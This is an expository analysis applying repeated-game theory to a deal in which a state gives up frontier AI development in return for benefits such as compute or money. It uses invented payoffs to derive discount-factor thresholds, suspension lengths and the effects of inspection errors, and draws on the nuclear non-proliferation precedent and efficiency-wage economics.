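# The repeated-game condition for a state to forgo frontier AI in exchange for benefits

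## The bargain and the game used to analyse it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these systems in very large data centres. One way to limit their dangers is a trade between states. One state, the recipient, agrees not to develop frontier AI. In return, another state or group of states, the provider, supplies benefits such as access to AI models, computing power or money for as long as the recipient complies.

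No court can enforce the deal if the recipient starts a frontier project in violation of it (a breakout) or the provider stops delivering the benefits. The deal therefore lasts only while each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists analyse such arrangements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the other did before.

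Whether states could compel each other to comply is debatable. Some writers imagine signatories holding the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a violator. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the more pessimistic case, where no state holds such keys and the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. The same conditions apply to the bargain here, except that the recipient could also lose a stream of benefits.

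### The nuclear precedent

Writers on AI cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, as the precedent for this bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they got a claim on civilian nuclear technology under Article IV, which commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a formal model of the same trade for AI, in which a lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

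Not everyone accepts that the NPT was a trade. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself in 1968 to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. They respond that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning support for the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division into nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the United States and the Soviet Union began revising the text in the second half of 1967 to meet their demands.

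Both accounts of the negotiation could be right. Swango's point about outsiders matters more for the incentive to sign, though, since a state that can get reactors without signing loses nothing by staying out. Most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and an AI deal would have to copy that later, conditional arrangement. Such a deal may also be premature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, includes Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. Boudreaux thinks a similar basis for AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would look like.

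### Inducements in recent AI proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the preceding two years and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require developers using more than a set amount of computing power to pass audits. They discuss joint research projects, sharing AI resources with states behind the frontier, and trade rules that shut uncertified countries out of certified markets. They consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives, but the provisions they list for the treaty include no benefits clause.

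*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty whose preamble is modelled on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suggests using benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage states to join. The draft's chip rules provide some of that access. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed to be approved, while sales to outsiders are presumed to be denied, and only parties may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Scher and colleagues call this a "positive incentive" to join. The benefit is unusual because the provider mostly supplies permission, and its value to the recipient is the difference between having supervised chips and having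 almost none.

The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) works similarly. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that inspectors had not found compliant, but could reconsider if such a state came into compliance.

None of these is purely an exchange of benefits for forgoing frontier AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues also has the United States and China restrain themselves, and it backs the inducement with economic sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of a violator's project. Removing these elements leaves a simpler deal, which isolates how much the benefits could do alone.

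### One year of the deal

Game theorists call a single year of the deal, considered by itself, the stage game. The four numbers used to describe it here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real country.

- The cost of restraint, a = 3, is what the recipient would earn in a year, net of cost, by developing frontier AI openly and without benefits.
- The benefit, b = 5, is what a year of the provider's supplies is worth to the recipient.
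- The one-shot gain, g = 4, is the extra payoff from breaking out while the supplies are still arriving.
- The value of restraint, h = 8, is what a year of the recipient's restraint is worth to the provider.

The table is based on two more assumptions: a recipient that holds back and receives nothing gets 0, and a benefit worth 5 to the recipient costs the provider 5, as a cash payment would. The first number in each cell is the recipient's payoff and the second is the provider's.

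| | Provider supplies | Provider withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient refrains | 5, 3 | 0, 8 |
| Recipient develops | 9, −5 | 3, 0 |

If both sides keep the deal, the provider gets 8 − 5 = 3. If the recipient secretly breaks out while the deal is in place, it gets 5 + 4 = 9, and the provider loses 5 and gets nothing in return.

The example sets the breakout payoff at 9, slightly above the 3 + 5 = 8 obtained by adding the income from open development to the benefit, on the assumption that the recipient can turn the supplied computing power to its own project before anyone reacts. Nuclear history gives this assumption some support. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely.

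### Why the deal fails if the parties play once

Both sides prefer the deal to no deal, since the recipient gets 5 instead of 3 and the provider gets 3 instead of 0. But the deal fails if the game is played only once, because the recipient does better by developing and the provider does better by withholding, whatever the other side does. If the provider supplies, the recipient earns 9 by developing and 5 by refraining. If the provider withholds, the recipient earns 3 by developing and 0 by refraining. The provider earns 8 by withholding and 3 by supplying if the recipient refrains, and 0 by withholding and −5 by supplying if the recipient develops.

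An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. The only equilibrium in the table is the bottom-right cell, where switching would lower the recipient's payoff from 3 to 0 and the provider's from 0 to −5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses payoffs of the same type for a different agreement, a pause in which two rival powers both stop advancing and no payments are made.

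The deal fails whichever side moves first. If the provider pays on 1 January and the recipient decides afterwards, the recipient gets 9 by continuing its project and 5 by refraining. If the recipient refrains all year and the provider's payment is due on 31 December, the provider gets 3 by paying and 8 by withholding the payment. A single payment at the start also fails, however large it is, because once the recipient has the money it can continue its project and the provider has nothing left to withhold.

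Critics of AI agreements often make a version of this argument. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses it by considering which type of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage in the race, which here means the smallest g. A smaller g helps, but it is not enough in a game played once, because the recipient breaks out whenever g is above zero.

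The result depends on development being attractive. For a state that feared its own frontier project enough, both a and g would be negative, and it would abstain without being offered benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores how that kind of self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It models a one-shot game and leaves a version played over time to future work. The bargain with benefits is for states that would rather build.

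### Why a known last year undoes the deal

Running the deal for several years does not solve the problem if the end date is fixed and known, even though the provider could respond to a breakout by stopping the benefits.

Suppose the deal runs for ten years. In year ten there is no later year to protect, so the parties act as they would in the one-shot game. The recipient develops, the provider withholds, and the recipient gets 3. The recipient will get that 3 whatever it does in year nine. If the provider supplies in year nine, the recipient gets 5 that year by complying and 9 by breaking out, so it breaks out. The provider anticipates this and does not supply. The same reasoning applies to year eight and every earlier year, so the deal collapses before the first delivery. This argument, called backward induction, would apply equally to a deal of fifty years.

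The argument holds only if both sides know exactly which year is the last and the stage game has only one equilibrium. With two or more equilibria, the parties could promise the better one as a reward for good behaviour near the end. The argument also assumes a lot of foresight. Governments might not reason backwards through fifty years, but they would still worry about the last two or three years of a fixed term.

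Some proposals do set fixed dates. Plan A of the AI Futures Project, as Gan summarises it, has the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In 2039, threatening to end the pause if the other side cheats would have little effect, because the pause would be about to end anyway, so another penalty would be needed to deter cheating. Finke raises a related problem: AI developers who are confident that an agreement will lapse can use its final period to prepare to expand. An expiry date is less damaging if there is a real chance of renewal, since neither side then knows which year will be the last.

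A deal can also have an implicit end date. In the model by Stafford and Trager, a leader that pays a laggard money not to race keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, so the leader has no reason to continue them. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader foresees that in turn and stops paying even earlier. Under some conditions, the two never make a deal. Sharing technology can avoid this problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still race if the leader reneges. Payments can also be sustained when discoveries come slowly, because the point at which the leader would stop paying is then far off.

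### Putting a present value on an open-ended deal

Backward induction has to start from a known last round, so experimenters who want to study open-ended play let chance decide when a game stops. In the AI race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were guaranteed five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, the game ended with probability 0.2. The expected length was nine rounds, and no player ever knew that the current round was the last.

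The 0.8 chance of another round served as the discount factor in that game. A discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. It can reflect impatience as well as the risk that the deal will have ended by next year. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 5 next year counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today, and the same benefit in two years counts as 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05.

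The present value of such a series is its sum. For a payoff of 1 every year, starting now and with no fixed end, the sum is V = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ and so on. Everything after the first 1 is the same series starting a year later, so V = 1 + δV, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, V is 10, so in the example benefits of 5 a year are worth 50 to the recipient today, and open development at 3 a year is worth 30. At δ = 0.5, V is only 2, so the benefits are worth 10 and open development is worth 6.

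### Threats that a provider would carry out

In a repeated game, a player chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible course of events, including violations. This creates a difficulty that does not arise in a single year, because a threat can deter as long as the other side believes it, even if carrying it out would be foolish.

Suppose the provider threatens to answer a breakout with a permanent trade embargo that would lose the provider 10 a year (another invented number). If the recipient believes the threat and complies, the embargo is never imposed and neither side gains by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium by the definition above. But restraint is worth only 8 a year to the provider. Even if the embargo restored restraint, the provider would get 8 − 10 = −2 a year, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A recipient that looked one step ahead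 would expect the provider not to impose the embargo, and would break out anyway.

Subgame perfection rules out such bluffs. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it at any point, including after a violation. The threat to stop the benefits meets this condition. Once the recipient is developing and both sides expect that to continue, the provider gets 0 by withholding and −5 by supplying, so it would withhold. The recipient, expecting no benefits, gets 3 by developing and 0 by refraining, so it would keep developing. After the breakdown, both sides therefore repeat the one-shot equilibrium. For the same reason, having no deal is always an equilibrium too, however patient the parties are, just as mutual racing remains one in Gan's game.

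In an open-ended deal with a credible threat, a state that breaks out risks losing future benefits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same mechanism among AI companies, where each firm keeps to a slower, safer pace as long as its rival appears to do so, because it expects that a race would start if its own cheating were discovered. A recipient state that breaks out still gets 9 this year instead of 5, but if the provider then stops the benefits for good, the state gets 3 instead of 5 in every later year. It therefore gains 4 once and loses 2 a year from then on. Losing one or two years of benefits would not outweigh the gain, since discounting brings even two years' losses to less than 4. The losses must last at least three years to outweigh it, and longer for a state that cares less about the future.

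## The basic condition: future benefits against the gain from breakout

Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) gives the general rule for agreements that no outsider enforces. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

Applying the rule requires an assumption about how the provider responds to a breakout. If the provider can only withhold benefits, its harshest response is to end them permanently after one detected violation, which game theorists call grim trigger. A state that breaks out loses less under milder responses, so the benefits are most likely to deter a breakout under grim trigger.

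### Deriving the condition

A recipient that complies gets b every year, which is worth b/(1 − δ) today. A recipient that breaks out gets b + g this year and a in every later year. Those later years are worth δa/(1 − δ) today, because the series starts a year from now. Complying is at least as good as breaking out if

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + g + δa/(1 − δ).

This year's benefit arrives whatever the recipient does, so b can come off both sides. On the left, b/(1 − δ) − b equals δb/(1 − δ), which leaves

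δb/(1 − δ) ≥ g + δa/(1 − δ).

Moving the last term to the left gives the basic condition:

δ(b − a)/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

The stake, s = b − a, is what the recipient loses each year once the benefits stop. The left side is the present value of losing s every year from next year on, and the right side is the gain from breaking out now. Bonatti (2015), in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, teaches the same condition as the rule of thumb that tomorrow's reward minus tomorrow's punishment must exceed today's temptation.

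In the invented example, with a = 3, b = 5 and g = 4, a recipient with δ = 0.9 gets 50 by complying and 9 + 27 = 36 by breaking out, so it complies. With δ = 0.5 it gets 10 by complying and 9 + 3 = 12 by breaking out, so it breaks out. The more patient state would not gain by planning to comply for three years and break out in the fourth, because in the fourth year it would face the same payoffs and open-ended future as now, and would again do better by complying.

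### How patient the recipient must be

Multiplying the basic condition by 1 − δ gives δs ≥ g − δg. Collecting the terms in δ gives the discount-factor threshold, the lowest δ at which compliance pays:

δ ≥ g/(g + s).

With g = 4 and s = 2, the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. At that value, the recipient is indifferent between complying and breaking out.

This formula is standard for games of this kind. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* applies it to a trade agreement in which each side gets 10 a year under free trade, 12 in a year when it alone protects its industries, and 4 a year in the trade war that follows. The one-year gain is 2 and the yearly loss is 6, so the threshold is 2/8 = 0.25. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), where people played against an AI system, the threshold was 0.35. The AI deal in the example needs a more patient party than either because the one-year gain from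 breakout is twice the yearly loss that follows.

Grim trigger also has to specify what the recipient does after its own breakout. Magazinnik examines a version in which each player reacts only to the other's violations, so a player that cheats goes back to cooperating. A patient victim would rather overlook the violation than end a profitable relationship, so the threat is credible only when δ is exactly at the threshold. The usual version avoids this problem because a violation by either side makes both stop cooperating.

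The table gives the threshold for other invented values of the benefit and the one-shot gain, with the cost of restraint fixed at a = 3.

| | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 | b = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 2 | none | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| g = 4 | none | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| g = 8 | none | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

With b = 3 the stake is zero, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Raising b from 4 to 5 increases the benefit by a quarter but doubles the stake, so the threshold falls quickly at first. The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to s, so 0.67 appears three times.

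Halving the one-shot gain from 4 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.50, and so does raising the benefit from 5 to 7. Designing an agreement so that the first defector gains little, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends, can therefore substitute for increasing the benefit.

### How large the benefit must be

A provider deciding what to offer would start from the recipient's discount factor and ask how large b has to be. Solving the basic condition for b gives

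b ≥ a + g(1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.8, the recipient's benefit must be at least 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 4. The minimum is about 3.4 at δ = 0.9 and 7 at δ = 0.5.

The formula is easier to interpret with an interest rate. If r is the yearly rate at which the recipient discounts the future, then δ = 1/(1 + r), and (1 − δ)/δ equals r. The minimum benefit becomes a + rg, which is the cost of restraint plus a year's interest on the gain the recipient forgoes. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25 per cent.

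Only the part of the benefit that exceeds the cost of restraint therefore deters breakout, so the total value of a package is a poor guide to whether it will hold. At δ = 0.8, a benefit of 3 a year has a present value of 15, more than three times the one-shot gain. It still has no deterrent effect, because a state that breaks out can earn the same 3 a year by developing on its own.

Lowering a by 1 lowers the minimum benefit by 1, whereas lowering g by 1 lowers it by only 0.25 at δ = 0.8. For a fairly patient state, most of the minimum benefit is compensation for the frontier programme it gives up. The minimum benefit is smallest for states that would earn little from such a programme, but their restraint may also be worth the least to the provider.

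### Joining and staying

A state that intends to comply is willing to join if b ≥ a. For the state to stay in, b must exceed a by at least g(1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.8, a benefit between 3 and 4 makes joining attractive but is too small to prevent a breakout.

Suppose b = 3.5. In present value, a state that never signs gets 15, one that signs and complies gets 17.5, and one that signs and breaks out at once gets 7.5 + 12 = 19.5. A state that planned to break out from the start would sign even if b were only 1, because it would get 5 + 12 = 17, which is still more than 15. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the benefit is large enough to deter breakout, and a provider that foresaw the breakout would not supply anything.

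Proposals for AI agreements tend to concentrate on getting states to join. Scholefield and colleagues favour benefit sharing as a way to attract signatories, and they report a suggestion that it could appeal even to leading states that want a larger share of the global market. The same benefits would keep a state in the agreement only if it lost them by cheating and the loss outweighed the gain from cheating.

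Gan's model of a pause between rival powers separates the condition for joining from the condition for staying. Monitoring deters secret advances, but each country has to pay for it, so deterrence sets a minimum amount of monitoring and willingness to join sets a maximum. In Gan's illustrative baseline, inspectors must be able to detect cheating at a rate of at least 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056. A recipient of benefits faces no such conflict, because a larger b makes it more willing both to join and to stay. The provider limits b because it has to pay for the benefits.

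Joining can require a larger benefit than staying. The basic case assumes that a state earns the same 3 a year whether it never signed or signed and cheated. If sanctions cost only violators 2 a year, and the provider would impose them, the state would earn just 1 a year after a breakout. At δ = 0.8, a benefit of 2 a year would then deter a breakout, but the state would still want at least 3 a year to join.

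### Price premiums and efficiency wages

Economists studying markets found conditions of the same form. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would deliver high quality when buyers cannot check it before they buy and no court enforces the promise. In their model buyers share information freely, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its future high-quality sales. This threat does not prevent cheating at the competitive price, which just covers the average cost of good quality and corresponds to b = a. High-quality sales earn no extra profit at that price, so a seller loses nothing by giving them up and always cheats.

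Buyers can keep the seller honest by paying more. Klein and Leffler conclude that the price must cover the added cost of quality and yield a normal rate of return on the gains the seller forgoes by not cheating. This has the same form as a + rg. They compare the extra payment to "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

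A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a dishonest seller can sell more bad goods at that price. Klein and Leffler show that raising the price still deters cheating unless the cheat can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the increase would have to exceed 20 times an honest seller's output.

An AI deal could have the same problem if the benefit is computing power, because a larger supply could support a larger breakout. Suppose each extra unit of b adds k to the one-shot gain. The left side of the basic condition then rises by δ/(1 − δ) and the right side by k, so a larger benefit helps only if k is below δ/(1 − δ). That limit is 4 at δ = 0.8 but only 1 at δ = 0.5, so adding computing power could make the deal less stable for an impatient state.

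Uncertainty raises the required benefits further. In Klein and Leffler's account, buyers who do not know a seller's costs pay an additional margin to reduce the risk of deception. Similarly, at δ = 0.8, a provider that thought a might be either 3 or 4 would have to offer 5 to be safe, which would be 1 a year more than necessary if a was 3.

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies similar reasoning to employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. Employers fire anyone they catch shirking, but dismissal is no penalty if the worker can immediately get an equally good job. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a penalty.

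*Efficiency Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) restates their condition for honest work. The wage must cover what a worker gets when unemployed, the cost of effort, and a premium. The first two correspond to the cost of restraint, a. The premium is the effort a shirker expects to save before the employer notices, multiplied by a rate that corresponds to r. That rate includes the interest rate, the chance that the job ends for other reasons, and the speed at which unemployed workers find new jobs.

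If a second provider was willing to supply a state that the first had cut off, the first would have to offer more to deter a breakout. More generous unemployment benefits similarly raise the wage that employers must pay, because they make dismissal less painful. If the second provider matched the first's offer, the state would lose nothing by being cut off, and no benefit from the first would deter a breakout. Providers would therefore need to agree not to supply a state that broke the deal.

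The comparison with markets is weaker on the provider's side. An employer can replace a worker it has fired, and a buyer can go to another seller. A provider that cuts off a recipient cannot get that country's restraint from anyone else, so the provider loses more by ending the deal.

Shapiro and Stiglitz also considered having workers post a bond, which they would forfeit if caught shirking. An AI deal could include a similar bond. At δ = 0.8 and b = 4, joining is worth 1 more per year to the recipient than staying out, or 5 in present value, so the recipient could post a bond of up to 5 and still be willing to join.

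Holding back early benefits would work in much the same way. The first year's benefit does not deter a breakout, because the recipient gets it either way. The provider could supply nothing in the first year and 4 a year afterwards. With g still at 4, that schedule would be just enough to deter a breakout and would be worth 16 to the recipient, compared with 15 for staying out.

Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that an employer holding a worker's bond has an incentive to allege shirking and keep the money. A state that has promised postponed benefits has the same incentive to allege a violation and withhold them. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) studies a principal that can commit to its current terms and an agent that can renege. In this model, every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches the terms that are best for the agent, so the agent's most generous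 treatment comes late. A provider state may be unable to commit even to this year's deliveries, which makes its promise of later generosity harder to believe.

### Assumptions of the basic case

The formulas assume that a, b and g are the same every year. This is doubtful for AI, because a frontier programme could become more valuable as the technology improves. If a starts at 3 and rises by 0.5 a year while b stays at 5, the stake reaches zero after four years. If both sides can foresee this, the deal has a known last year and unravels from the start, however patient the recipient is.

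A benefit that grew along with *a* would avoid that problem. If the recipient expects the benefit to grow, the provider can offer less at first, because the recipient has more to lose later. Klein and Leffler similarly find that sellers who expect demand to rise need a smaller premium to stay honest.

The basic case also assumes that the provider always detects a breakout after exactly one year and never mistakes compliance for a violation. Slower detection would let the recipient collect the gain for longer and postpone its losses, while false alarms would cut off benefits to a state that had complied.

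Finally, the gain from breakout lasts only one year. After that, the recipient earns a, the same as a state that had developed openly all along. If its secret project gave it a lasting lead, it would earn more than a in later years and lose less than s when the benefits stopped.

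## Permanent and temporary withdrawal of benefits

Grim trigger deters the widest range of recipients. If inspectors never made mistakes, it would also have no downside, because the recipient would comply and the provider would never have to end the deal. But inspectors do make mistakes, and under grim trigger one false accusation would permanently end the benefits for a state that had complied. A forgiving strategy limits that damage, but it also gives a state less to lose by breaking out.

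### How long a suspension must last

Suppose the provider answers a breakout by withholding the benefits for T years and then resumes the deal. The recipient develops openly in the meantime, so it loses the stake, s, in each of those years. Complying is at least as good as breaking out if

s(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ g.

The series in brackets sums to δ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). As T grows, δ^T shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches the basic condition for permanent withdrawal.

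Each term in the series is less than 1, so the state loses less than T × s from a suspension of T years. To deter the state, the suspension therefore has to last more than g/s years, however patient the state is. In the invented example, g/s is 4/2 = 2, so a two-year suspension is never enough, while a three-year suspension is enough if δ is at least about 0.81.

| Length of suspension | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
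| --- | --- |
| 2 years | none |
| 3 years | 0.81 |
| 4 years | 0.74 |
| 5 years | 0.71 |
| 10 years | 0.67 |
| Permanent | 0.67 |

Withdrawing benefits for ten years deters violations almost as well as withdrawing them permanently, because a state that is only just patient enough to comply gives little weight to anything that happens after ten years.

The minimum length of a suspension rises with the one-shot gain, g. If g doubled to 8, the suspension would have to last more than four years, and a five-year suspension would deter only states with a δ of about 0.93 or more. A treaty that fixed the length in advance could therefore stop deterring breakout if breakout became more lucrative.

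Fudenberg and Maskin describe an early form of permanent withdrawal in work by Friedman, where players respond to any violation by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for good. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) then proved a more general result. Each player has a worst credible punishment, and threatening it after every violation, large or small, can sustain any outcome that more elaborate threats could. If a player deviates during its own punishment, the punishment starts again from the beginning.

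Abreu's result would favour grim trigger even for minor violations, because permanent withdrawal is the provider's harshest threat in the AI deal. But the result applies when everyone can see what the others did. In that case, a threat strong enough to deter is never carried out, so its severity does not matter.

### Earning the benefits back

Tit for tat is a simpler forgiving strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. A provider that plays it withholds benefits for one year after a breakout and supplies them again after a year of restraint. One year can be enough, even though a fixed suspension has to last at least three, because the recipient has to refrain during that year to get the benefits back and so earns 0 instead of 3. By breaking out, the recipient gains 4 this year and loses 5 next year, so it complies if δb ≥ g, which here means that δ is at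 least 0.8.

Tit for tat works badly if both sides play it, because a single breakout or false alarm starts a cycle of retaliation. The year after a breakout, the provider withholds benefits, while the recipient refrains from developing because the provider delivered the year before. The next year, the provider supplies benefits because the recipient refrained, and the recipient develops because the provider withheld them. They keep alternating, and the recipient averages 4.5 a year and the provider 1.5, compared with 5 and 3 under the deal.

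The provider can avoid the cycle by withholding benefits until the recipient verifiably restores compliance. Suppose the recipient has to stop its project for a year without benefits while inspectors confirm that it has stopped. The year starts again if the recipient resumes development, and the recipient does not retaliate for the missing benefits. The threshold is still 0.8. A recipient that has already broken out will accept the year without benefits if 5δ is at least 3, so δ must be at least 0.6.

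Requiring two years of compliance without benefits would make breakout less attractive, but it would also make returning less attractive. Only a state with a δ of about 0.77 or more would comply for both years, and a less patient one would keep developing.

This rule has an advantage over a fixed suspension, which would restore the benefits on schedule even if the frontier project was still running. The Secure Chips Agreement has a similar provision for states that come into compliance. However, the rule assumes that a state can undo its breakout, which may not be possible if it has already copied a trained model.

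### The temptation to renegotiate

Subgame perfection allows permanent withdrawal even when both sides would do better by restarting the deal, because it requires only that neither side could gain by acting alone. After a breakout, though, the two governments could talk. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who believe cooperation can work will not give it up just because one of them cheated once. A recipient that expected the deal to resume after a violation would have little reason to comply.

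The same objection applies to suspending benefits for a fixed time. One month into a three-year suspension, both governments would gain by ending it.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer to switch to another part of their own plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a punishment can meet this test if the offender cooperates without reward for a while and normal play then resumes. The AI equivalent is the year in which the recipient shows restraint but receives no benefits. The provider gets restraint worth 8 and supplies nothing, which is better than the 3 it gets from the deal, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The recipient accepts the year because the benefits resume afterward.

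Farrell and Maskin show that if the players are patient enough, such punishments can sustain every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that gives each side more than it could secure alone. Günther (2017) later found an error in the proof of their general theorem, but Farrell and Maskin's conditions for an agreement to survive renegotiation still hold.

In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, an efficient collusive agreement survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least almost a third of the profits. Cooperation is easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma because the victim can profit from the punishment. A provider whose own companies lost sales during a suspension of benefits would profit less, and might be keener to end it.

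Like a bond, the year without benefits gives the provider an incentive to find violations, because the state forgoes frontier AI that year and gets nothing in return. Inspectors who do not answer to the provider would be safer judges of whether the state has resumed compliance.

### False alarms and missed violations

Let q be the probability that inspectors detect a breakout in the year it happens, and ε the probability that they report one in a year when the recipient complied. We assume that the deal continues after an undetected breakout, so the recipient faces the same choice the next year.

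Let W be what the deal is worth to a compliant recipient above having no deal. Under grim trigger, the recipient gets s more this year than it would without the deal, and the deal survives into next year with probability 1 − ε. So W = s + δ(1 − ε)W, which gives

W = s/(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

A breakout adds g this year but lowers the chance of survival from 1 − ε to 1 − q. Compliance pays if δ(q − ε)W is at least g, or in full

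δ(q − ε)s/(1 − δ(1 − ε)) ≥ g.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make the deal worth less and make compliance a less reliable way of keeping it. If inspectors accused innocent and guilty states equally often, q − ε would be zero and no benefit would deter a breakout. With invented values of q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the threshold under grim trigger rises from 0.67 to about 0.75.

Under a T-year suspension, an accusation postpones the deal instead of ending it. The recipient then loses (1 − δ^T)W and not the whole of W, so the condition becomes

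δ(q − ε)(1 − δ^T)W ≥ g, where W = s/(1 − δ(1 − ε) − εδ^(T+1)).

The table compares three responses at δ = 0.9. Without errors, the deal would be worth 20 to the recipient above no deal.

| Response to a reported breakout | Worth of the deal if the recipient complies | Expected loss from breaking out | Deters a gain of 4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year suspension | 17.8 | 3.3 | No |
| Four-year suspension | 17.3 | 4.02 | Yes, barely |
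| Permanent withdrawal | 13.8 | 9.3 | Yes |

At this δ, a three-year suspension would be enough if inspectors made no errors. With errors, the suspension has to last four years, and the deal is then worth 3.5 more to the recipient than under grim trigger. A recipient that never cheated would still spend, on average, about one year in six under suspension. Under grim trigger, it would have a better than even chance of permanently losing the deal within 14 years.

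Permanent withdrawal has a larger safety margin. It would deter breakout until the detection probability q fell to about 0.37, whereas the four-year suspension fails if q drops even slightly below 0.8. If inspectors caught only half of all breakouts, the suspension would have to last ten years, and the deal would be worth 15.5. A provider that is unsure how often its inspectors would catch a breakout might therefore choose a longer suspension than the formula requires.

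Better evidence can make both errors less harmful. Suppose the provider acts only if a second, independent inspection confirms the first. The chance of detecting a breakout falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but the chance of a false alarm falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. A four-year suspension is then slightly too short, but a five-year one is enough. The deal is worth 19.8, nearly as much as with perfect inspection. The improvement would be smaller if the same faulty intelligence could mislead both teams.

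Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make a similar assumption about undetected cheating. In their model, one state promises not to arm but might secretly invest in weapons. If the investment fails, the deal continues unless the other side detected it, in which case the deal ends permanently. As in the condition above, the chance of losing the deal times the deal's value must outweigh the temptation to arm.

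For a secret AI project, the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Records of chip purchases or a defecting engineer might expose the project years later, and that possibility would deter the state more than the formula implies. If the project succeeded before anyone noticed, the state might gain a lasting advantage, and the threat of suspension would deter it less. Improving inspection can also harm the recipient. In Coe and Vaynman's model, opening up to monitoring makes cheating easier to detect but can weaken the state if a conflict follows.

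### Punishing a state that has not cheated

If the condition holds, the recipient complies, so every breakout that inspectors report is a false alarm. Because both governments can work this out, it may seem pointless for the provider to suspend benefits.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same thing in cartels. In their model, firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether the price fell because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, then resume the cartel.

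No firm in the model ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand sets off every price war, but they must still fight each one, because if they excused low prices, each firm would gain by secretly producing more. A provider would have to be equally strict and suspend benefits even when it was fairly sure that the recipient was innocent. This would be hard to defend in public, and a government that expected to back down would do better to agree on an automatic rule beforehand.

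Green and Porter also point out that the most profitable cartel in this setting restricts output less than a monopoly would. The firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. An AI deal could make a similar trade by allowing the recipient some research below the frontier. If that lowered what the recipient gave up by complying, it would increase the stake and allow shorter suspensions, though the provider would get less restraint in return for the benefits.

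### When a state may be unable to comply

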